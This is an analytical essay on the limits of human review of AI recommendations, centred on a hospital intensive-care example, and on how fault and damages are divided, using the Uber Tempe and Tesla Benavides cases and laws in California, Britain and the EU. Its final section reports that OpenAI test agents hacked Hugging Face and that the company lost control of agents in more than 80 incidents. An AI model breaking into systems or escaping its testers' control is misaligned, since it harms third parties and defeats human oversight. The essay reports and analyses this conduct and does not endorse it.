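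Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors affected only those three cases, the gap in them was about twice as large. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so time pressure is unlikely to fully explain the lower scores. However, the trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that the doctors would have done better on their own.

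Operators may also accept recommendations they distrust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The study contrasts this with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice when classifying images in their own specialty. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. A hospital that leaves the night shift to junior doctors may therefore review AI output least reliably when the fewest colleagues are available to help.

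Making operators feel responsible may not make them oversee a system more carefully. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which people generally accepted responsibility for what happens while they use a self-driving car. Yet their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong, and the more they trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware of the situation. The study measured intentions rather than behavior, but it gives reason to doubt that telling doctors they hold 20% of the responsibility for a decision will make them read more charts.

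Changing how the machine presents its advice can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined the ratings of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This would help less in version B, because other models that received the same faulty data could make the same mistake.

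AI assistance can also improve a review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met legal requirements. An assistant that cited the relevant documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their review time by more than a quarter. The citations may have helped by leading people to the evidence.

But a better display does not always improve review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who checked the work of AI agents. Participants missed small errors with serious effects when they had to read a long record of the agent's steps. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made them faster and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Doctors could likewise tell their hospital that a new screen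 had improved their reviews when they were no more accurate than before.

Missing information is particularly hard for reviewers to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects earlier results on human reviewers. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them caught 50.4% of the facts that had been left out of a text. In another, 12 radiologists looked for missing words that could be detected from the report alone, and each caught between 42% and 92% of them.

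None of these experiments measured what happens on a real ward over months. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on human oversight consists largely of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial tasks. These experiments show that trained reviewers can miss many errors even under good conditions, but a hospital can't use the results to estimate how many errors its own doctors would miss.

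### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor who reviews well in the first month may review less well after a year of relying on the system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but continued to do some examinations without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

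The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction of AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop could mean that the doctors had come to depend on the AI, but the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to it. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

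A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared after adjustment for differences such as the patients' age.

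The two studies do not clearly contradict each other. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish one. The studies also used different AI systems and measures of detection. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, though it does not seem inevitable, and a hospital has good reason to test for it.

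A hospital can check whether a doctor is losing skill by recording the doctor's own assessment before the system displays its recommendation, then tracking whether these first assessments become less accurate over the year. This puts no patient at extra risk, because the doctor still sees the recommendation before making the final decision.

### Time per case

The easiest check is to calculate from the roster whether the operator had enough time, which doesn't require examining any individual decisions. A doctor who reviews 120 cases in an eight-hour shift without breaks has four minutes for each. If the hospital has timed careful reviews and found that they take five minutes on average, the doctor had time to review only 96 of the 120 cases carefully.

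An average of four minutes per case could mean four minutes for every patient, or 19 minutes each for 20 difficult patients and one minute each for the other 100. Spending more time on difficult cases may be sensible, but the doctor will probably miss any system errors among the 100 cases that look easy. An inspector should therefore look at how the times vary, especially for ward recommendations.

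Even detailed timings do not show what the doctor was thinking. Doctors can game the check by leaving a chart open while they do something else, and managers can game it by reporting one average for a quiet ward and a busy one. The study of debt claims also showed that a short review is not always a poor one. A minimum time per case works best as a limit on how much work managers assign, and is a poor basis for judging an individual doctor.

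### Reversal rates

The next check is how often the doctor disagrees with the system. Confirming every recommendation is more suspicious when there are more cases or the system has a higher error rate. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, the chance that 20 recommendations contain no errors is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 100 recommendations, it is 0.6%, so confirming all 100 is strong evidence that the doctor has missed an error.

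Comparing doctors can also help if the hospital assigns patients to them at random. If two doctors each review 1,000 recommendations, and one reverses 1% while the other reverses 9%, differences between their patients are unlikely to explain the gap. At least one of the doctors is probably reviewing badly, though the rates do not show which.

As with ResQu, a doctor can raise this rate by reversing decisions at random. Less obviously, a doctor can reverse only borderline cases, where either decision would be defensible, and so appear independent without ever challenging the system on a patient whose life depends on the decision.

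### Whether reversals help patients

In the intensive-care case, the doctor reverses 35 of the 700 ward recommendations. Suppose the system was wrong about 35 of the 700 patients, and that 21 of the doctor's reversals corrected an error while 14 were mistakes. The review then reduces the number of wrong decisions from 35 to 28. Of these 28 patients, 14 need intensive care but are still on the ward, and 14 have gone to intensive care unnecessarily. Counting errors understates the benefit of the review, because an unnecessary transfer is usually less dangerous than a missed one.

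To find these numbers, the hospital can ask a panel of other doctors what they would have done in each case. The panel sees the patient's chart up to the decision, but not the recommendation, the decision or the outcome. The hospital cannot get these numbers by comparing death rates, because doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, so more of the transferred patients may die even if every reversal was right.

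Panels are expensive, and they are better at checking reversals than at finding missed errors. They can examine all 35 reversals, but the 14 missed errors are among 665 confirmed recommendations, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about two. If the hospital checked only reversals, a doctor could get a perfect score by reversing the five most obvious errors and confirming the other 30.

### Planted errors

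Because real errors are rare and hard to identify, a hospital can add deliberate ones. It could take past cases in which the right decision is now clear, attach a wrong recommendation to each and mix them into the doctor's queue. Planting errors in the recommendations for current patients would be riskier, because a software fault could let one take effect.

Suppose a doctor catches 60 of 100 planted errors. The true catch rate could be somewhat higher or lower, since another 100 cases would give a slightly different result. A standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

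[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate (0.6), n is the number of planted errors (100) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 50% to 69%. If real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, the doctor would miss between 11 and 17 of the system's 35 wrong ward recommendations.

The result would be clear evidence of failure if the hospital required a catch rate of 75%, but not if it required 65%. It would also not prove that this doctor is worse than a colleague who caught 70. If the doctor had caught six of only 10 planted errors, the interval would run from 31% to 83%, too wide to be useful. But large tests take time. If one case in 50 is planted, 100 planted errors require 5,000 reviews, or 500 hours at ten an hour. A hospital might therefore test a whole team together.

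*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* emphasizes that a catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate. One automated method in that study could look sensitive only because it flagged 98.7% of the notes with no planted error. The doctor's test should therefore include correct recommendations too. A doctor who catches 60% of errors while reversing 2% of correct recommendations is a useful check, but reversing 60% of all recommendations at random would catch about as many errors.

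Airports have run tests like this since around 2000. Software known as threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software reveals that the threat was fake and records a hit. If the screener lets the bag through, the software reports the miss. Supervisors can use the results to decide who needs more training.

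The false threats also help keep screeners alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for objects missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planted errors could help doctors in the same way by making errors less rare. But a doctor who does well while the hospital plants many errors may do worse when it stops.

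Threat image projection tests only whether the screener can read an X-ray. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body scans and searches. A hospital's doctors could catch most planted errors and the hospital could still fail its patients if nobody moves a patient after a doctor reverses the automated decision.

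Planted errors may also differ from real ones. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists searched radiology reports, some of which contained invented findings and other planted errors. They raised only three false alarms in 32 readings of reports with nothing planted. However, they judged 71% of the invented findings clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to matter. A hospital should therefore ask doctors outside the test whether its planted errors would have harmed anyone.

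The test should also include errors of omission. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were cases of missing information. A test with only wrong numbers would not have revealed this weakness.

Results can change when reviewers move from planted errors to real ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, one AI method caught 24.6% of medical notes with a planted omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. On notes from commercial products, it caught 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission but flagged 22.4% of those in which other checks had found no problem. The results differed partly because the real notes lacked several facts, while each planted error removed only one. This test used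 AI reviewers, but doctors' results could shift for the same reason.

Doctors can game the test by warning each other about planted cases or by learning to recognise them, for example from an unusual patient number. Managers can game it by planting obvious errors. An outside body should therefore choose the errors, keep them secret and replace them regularly.

### After a failed check

The hospital should decide in advance what happens when a check fails. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. Without a set trigger, the hospital may respond to a low catch rate only with another training course.

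The response should depend on which condition is missing:

| What the records show | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor catches errors early in the shift but not late in it | Time or fatigue | A lighter caseload |
| The doctor misses errors even with plenty of time | Skill | Training, and a second reviewer until the results improve |
| The doctor's first assessment is right, but the final decision follows the machine | Too much trust in the machine, or fear of refusing | Less machine autonomy, and an inquiry into how managers treat refusals |
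| No doctor catches a certain kind of error | Missing information | Suspension for the affected patients until doctors can see the data |

A lighter caseload is usually the first thing to try, because it also helps identify the cause. Suppose the hospital cuts the load from 120 cases per shift to 80, which gives the doctor six minutes for each. If the catch rate rises from 60% to 80%, time was the main problem. If it stays at 60%, the hospital should look at skill and information.

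A hospital could reduce the machine's autonomy by having it display its measurements but no longer recommend a bed, or by requiring a doctor to approve each transfer before it begins. Both changes create more work for doctors, so a hospital that is short of staff may have to use the system for fewer patients.

Suspending the system is appropriate if care without it would be safer, or if nobody knows how far an error has spread. But suspension is not always the safest response to poor review. If the system is wrong about 50 patients in 1,000 and doctors working alone would be wrong about 80, switching it off would mean 30 more wrong decisions. In that case, the hospital could keep the system running while it repairs the review process, but it should stop claiming that the review protects patients, and it should not hold doctors responsible for errors they had little chance of catching under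 that process.

Test results should lead to support before discipline. If doctors can lose their jobs over one bad score, they have a strong reason to try to spot the planted cases, and the hospital will lose its best source of information about its reviews.

### Decisions too fast to review

Some systems act too quickly for people to review their decisions meaningfully, however many staff are assigned. A trading program can place thousands of orders before a person has read one, and a ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a missile. Checks on caseloads and catch rates are useless when nobody reviews individual decisions.

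Decisions are sometimes fast because of how the system was designed. Uber's system detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash, so it could have been designed to warn the driver earlier, although drivers would soon learn to ignore warnings about every uncertain object. Designers should have to show that a decision must be that fast before they remove the person from it.

When people cannot review each decision, they can still be responsible for setting limits in advance. They can decide where the system may operate, for how long, how much it may do and what will make it stop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* uses the term "human-in-command" for arrangements in which people determine at a high level how a system works. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460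 million. Nobody could have reviewed those orders one by one, but an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped them early. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later penalised the firm for lacking adequate safeguards.

This reply makes people, usually managers or engineers, responsible for a policy rather than for each decision made under it. A rule for such systems should therefore give the minimum role to whoever sets the limits, not to the operator on duty. Those people need the same authority, information, time, skill and protection as a reviewer. They can also fail in the same way, by approving limits so loose that the system never reaches them. An inspector can test for this by simulating a fault and checking whether the system stops.

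Limits set in advance are a poor substitute for review when the right decision depends on facts about an individual that nobody could have known beforehand. The hospital could not rely on such limits for its ward decisions, because a patient can usually wait the few minutes it takes to read a chart. If its doctors do not have those minutes, the hospital has hired too few doctors or given the system too many patients.

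## Dividing blame and damages after an accident

If the patient in the intensive-care case dies despite the hospital's checks, the family has to prove what went wrong before a court will make anyone pay. The court then divides the damages among those at fault, the family collects the money, and whoever paid may try to recover some of it from the others. A 20% floor affects these stages differently, and a doctor assigned 20% of the damages may end up paying nothing or much more than 20%.

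### Proving fault

The family would need the log of who opened the chart and when, the recommendation as the doctor saw it, the data it was based on and the staffing roster. The hospital and the developer hold all these records. In version A, the access log is strong evidence of negligence because it shows the doctor never opened the chart. In version B, the family would have to find an error in data that even the doctor could not see, and would probably need an expert to examine the developer's software.

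Developers do not always produce such data willingly. In the lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash in Florida, Tesla said it did not have certain records from the car. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered them from the car's computer.

A claim against the person who used a system can therefore be easier to prove than one against the company that built it. In 2024, Tom Lawton and colleagues warned in the *Future Healthcare Journal* that clinicians could become "liability sinks", people who absorb the liability for an AI system's errors because they are easier to sue than the developer. Unlike a moral crumple zone, which is mainly about blame, a liability sink is about money, so a doctor could have to pay even if everyone agreed that the software was at fault. An unconditional floor would make this worse, because the family's lawyers would know that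 a claim against the doctor was worth at least 20% of the damages.

### Who pays the €1 million

Under comparative fault, a court assigns each party a percentage of the fault and divides the loss accordingly. Suppose the damages in version A are €1 million, and a floor raises the doctor's share from 10% to 20%, leaving the hospital and the developer with 40% each. Under several liability, where each party owes only its own share, the doctor owes €200,000.

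The injured person can also be at fault. If the patient had disconnected a sensor, a court might assign the patient 10% of the fault, and the family could then recover only €900,000. The rule setting the floor would have to specify whether the doctor owes 20% of that sum (€180,000) or 20% of the whole loss (€200,000).

Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the whole sum from any liable party. This protects the family if one party is bankrupt, but a doctor with a 20% share could have to pay the full €1 million and then claim €400,000 each from the hospital and the developer. If the developer had no money, courts would commonly divide its €400,000 between the other two in proportion to their shares, and the doctor would end up paying about €333,000. Without the floor, the doctor would pay about €182,000 in the same situation. In version B, the floor would raise the doctor's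 payment from nothing to €333,000.

Employer liability protects the doctor. The hospital has to pay for its employees' wrongs, so the family would normally claim from the hospital, which would pay €600,000 for its own share and the doctor's. But this protection normally depends on the employee having done something wrong. If a floor made the doctor in version B pay without being at fault, the hospital could argue that it had no wrong to cover, which would leave this doctor less protected than a careless one.

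Indemnity is a right to make someone else cover a loss. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's House of Lords allowed an employer to recover damages from a lorry driver who had negligently injured a fellow employee. The employer's insurers brought the claim, and British insurers later agreed not to use this right in ordinary cases. California, by contrast, generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs.

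| Rule, with a 20% floor | What the doctor pays the family | What the doctor bears in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Each party owes only its own share | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| The same, but the patient is 10% at fault | €180,000 | €180,000 |
| Joint and several liability, everyone can pay | Up to €1,000,000 | €200,000 |
| Joint and several liability, the developer is bankrupt | Up to €1,000,000 | €333,000 |
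| The hospital pays for the doctor | Nothing | Nothing |
| The hospital pays, then recovers the doctor's share | Nothing | €200,000 |

Contracts can change who pays yet again. If the hospital agreed, when it bought the system, to cover any claims arising from its use, the hospital would also pay the developer's €400,000. The developer would then pay nothing, even if the court found it at fault. Lawmakers who want the doctor to personally pay a minimum share would have to override employer liability and insurance. Restricting these clauses in purchase contracts, so that the developer pays its share, seems more useful because the developer can fix the software.

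### The Tempe crash

Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe on 18 March 2018. The safety driver was Rafaela Vasquez. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The board also criticised others. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, an Associated Press report, lists the contributing factors as Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board attributed Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also found that Uber had increased the risk by turning off the car's automatic emergency braking and relying on the driver to intervene.

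The phrase "probable cause" makes the driver sound more responsible than Uber, but the board did not assign shares of fault. American law also bars the board's reports from civil lawsuits for damages. The findings are compatible with holding Uber mostly responsible, because the driver's lapse occurred in a job that Uber had designed and hardly supervised.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road.

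Because of the plea, no jury decided what Vasquez had been doing. The authorities said she was streaming a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. If her lawyers were right, Uber's own messaging system distracted her, which would strengthen the case against Uber but would not excuse her for looking away.

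No court divided the damages either, because Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. A 20% floor for the operator would have added nothing to the criminal case, in which the driver was the only person convicted. Charging Uber would not have required the court to reduce her guilt, because criminal responsibility is not a fixed total to be divided among defendants. A minimum duty on the deployer could have made more difference, for example by letting a regulator penalise Uber for poor supervision even without a criminal charge.

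### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury assigned percentages of blame after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck a couple standing nearby, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

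In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on the website CarComplaints, reports the total award against Tesla as $242,570,000.

McGee's share of the compensation was $86.43 million, but he had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant at the trial. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most negligence claims in 2006, so the victims could not collect his share from Tesla. Under the older rule, they could have sought the full $129 million from the company.

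The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports the company's view that carmakers don't "insure the world against harm" by reckless drivers. That is a good argument against making Tesla pay for everything, and the jury partly accepted it by putting two-thirds of the fault on McGee. But it is not a defense against the claim that Tesla's own statements encouraged drivers to rely on Autopilot too much.

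Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). After the verdict, it asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom denied the request in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

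The dispute then moved to a federal appeals court. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), citing Electrek, reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July 2026 supporting overturning the verdict. If the verdict stands, they asked the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as they believe Florida law requires. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

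The fallback argument, that punitive damages are limited to three times compensation, helps Tesla only if the court counts just Tesla's share of the compensation. Three times that share, $42.57 million, is about $128 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded. If only Tesla's share counts, each percentage point of fault shifted from Tesla to the driver would save Tesla $1.29 million in compensation and lower the limit on punitive damages by $3.87 million. A minimum share of fault for operators could therefore reduce a company's punitive damages as well as the compensation it owes.

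A 20% floor would not have changed this verdict, because the jury assigned the driver, McGee, 67% of the blame. If the jury had assigned McGee only 10%, the floor would have saved Tesla $12.9 million in compensation. The victims would have had to seek that sum from McGee, a private individual who might not have been able to pay it.

### Three laws that pull in different directions

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that courts would struggle with autonomous systems, because liability usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm and was to blame for it.

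The law still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", according to its text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The legal commentary in Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* points out that this is not strict liability, which would make defendants pay without proof of fault.

In the intensive-care case, Californian law would prevent both the developer and the doctor who used the system from arguing that the AI had acted on its own. The developer could still argue that the doctor should have opened the chart, and would have more reason to do so because it could no longer blame the system. In version B, the doctor could still argue that no careful doctor would have foreseen the error, but under an unconditional floor the doctor would owe the first 20% of the damages even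 if that defence succeeded.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the operator instead of setting a minimum level of criminal responsibility. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat generally commits no offence through the way it drives. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to regulators for the car's behaviour. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and loses the protection if the car asks them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed.

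Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately. Neither Vasquez's car nor McGee's would have qualified, because both drivers were supposed to watch the road. This seems the right test, since a company must either show that its car is safe without a human monitor or accept that it is selling driver assistance. The Act leaves compensation mainly to a 2018 law, under which the insurer pays the victims of a crash caused by a self-driving car and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The British government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

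A similar rule for hospitals would require a regulator to decide in advance whether the intensive-care system was safe enough to act alone. If so, the doctor would not answer for its individual decisions. Otherwise, the hospital would have to give the doctor enough time to review its decisions properly. The hospital could no longer tell doctors to trust the system on busy nights and then hold them to the standard of someone who had checked everything.

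The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim from the developer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A family must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the family has shown to be likely. Courts can also order the developer to disclose evidence, which would help most in version B.

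The family in version B might still lose under the directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a system that is wrong about 5% of patients may still meet that standard. If the error came from the hospital's own records, the developer could argue that its software worked as intended. If the hospital bought the system before the cut-off date, the 1985 directive would apply, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

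If the family proves a defect, the developer cannot reduce their compensation because a third party also made a mistake. In version A, the family could collect the full €1 million from the developer even though the doctor never opened the chart. A 20% floor would matter only afterwards, if national law let the developer recover €200,000 from the doctor or the hospital. The family would gain nothing from the floor, and the company whose product was defective would get back part of what it paid.

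The directive does not cover claims that doctors or hospitals used the system negligently. National law still governs those claims, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims about AI easier to prove.

### Whether people already blame the human

One reason to set a minimum for human responsibility is the fear that people will blame the machine and excuse its operator. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the reverse in four studies with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Some read about a team of two people, and others about a person working with an AI system. The story gave no reason to think that either member had caused the mistake.

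Participants then rated a human member's responsibility from 0 to 100. In some studies they imagined being that person, and in others they judged someone else.

| Study | Participants | Mistake | Person rated | Paired with AI | Paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discrimination | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsification and irresponsible lending | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
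| 2 | (same study) | Filing error | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Irresponsible lending | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 | Discrimination | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | (same study) | Discrimination | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human received 7 to 14 more points when the partner was an AI system. In all-human teams in the fourth study, participants gave themselves about 10 points fewer than they gave another person. Replacing the human partner with AI raised the rating they gave themselves by about the same amount, enough to cancel out the usual tendency to judge oneself more leniently.

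Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as more constrained in what it could do, and so less responsible for the result. The researchers also tested whether participants felt that AI threatened their self-worth or thought it lacked a mind, but neither explained the effect.

The result is fairly consistent, since all six comparisons point the same way. But the effect in the first study was small, and the researchers did not preregister the studies, so readers cannot check the analysis against a plan made in advance. All the scenarios were about bank loans, and people who imagine making a mistake may answer differently from people who could lose their jobs over one.

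Some experiments on road accidents agree with these results. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a driver and an automated car both made mistakes, participants blamed the driver more. This resembles version A and the Florida crash. Carro and Lagnado's results are similar, except that mentioning a developer lowered the user's rating. A court normally hears about the developer and the employer too, so it may focus less on the operator than these participants did.

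Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found the opposite, with people blaming AI more than a human for the same error. For instance, Peng Liu and Yong Du found in 2022 that participants judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it than when a human did. Nyilasy and colleagues think the results differ because such experiments treat the person and the machine as separate, while theirs put them in one team. That is plausible, but they did not test it by presenting the same accident both ways.

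A 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues is closer to the intensive-care case than the loan studies are. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had detected the bleed, but 50% did when the AI had missed it too. When the story included no AI, 56% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from 50%. A shared error therefore did not make jurors noticeably harsher on the radiologist. In both versions of the intensive-care case, the system and the doctor made the same mistake, so a jury might be less severe on the doctor than the loan studies suggest.

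These experiments give little support to a general floor. The average ratings in the loan studies ran from 41 to 66, and the Florida jury gave the driver 67%. A rating is not a percentage of damages, and the averages don't show how many participants gave the human very little. Still, if people usually assign operators more than 20%, a floor will mostly change the outcome when a judge or jury has weighed the evidence and found the operator barely at fault. Some of those operators may have been assigned too little blame, but others will be like the doctor in version B.

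A legal minimum could also affect cases where jurors would have assigned the operator more than the minimum anyway. Jurors who know that an operator must bear at least 20% of the responsibility might infer that operators are usually at fault and assign a larger share. Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors the same case with and without the minimum.

However, the person most at fault may not be the one who pays. Tesla was ordered to pay $242.57 million even though McGee was assigned two-thirds of the fault. Operators whose employers pay for everything may face public criticism but owe nothing. A defender of the floor could say that operators will be careful only if they have to pay something themselves, but that argument supports a small payment by negligent operators, not an automatic share of the damages.

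### When nobody was operating the system

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. No one had the job of approving each decision before it took effect. The lawsuits that followed therefore had to identify someone responsible for decisions made before the attack or for failing to stop it.

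The first suit came in September from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST asked for a court order rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, so LASST based its right to sue on the staff time and money it had diverted to deal with the attack.

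LASST relies partly on AB 316, which would stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted alone. But the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so a court may first have to decide whether LASST's diverted resources count as such harm. LASST also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law, which requires proof of knowledge. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's claim that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. AB 316 does not help LASST prove that knowledge, because it bars a defence and does not establish what anyone knew.

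California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. He accuses them of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

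Bonta rejects the idea that the agents' autonomy left nobody responsible. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state dismissing talk of "rogue" AI and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This argument is close to Khomkhunsorn's view of what deployers can foresee, and it does not require proving what any agent knew.

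OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company's statement, which Smalley (2026) quotes in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, also cites the technical report and the independent report it published after the attack, and its stronger safeguards. If other laboratories have the same problem, that may show how hard it is to solve, but it also suggests that OpenAI had reason to expect trouble, which California has to prove.

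The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the return of money or profits OpenAI obtained through them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted differently, for example one violation for each misleading statement to each customer. The orders could matter more than the penalties because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

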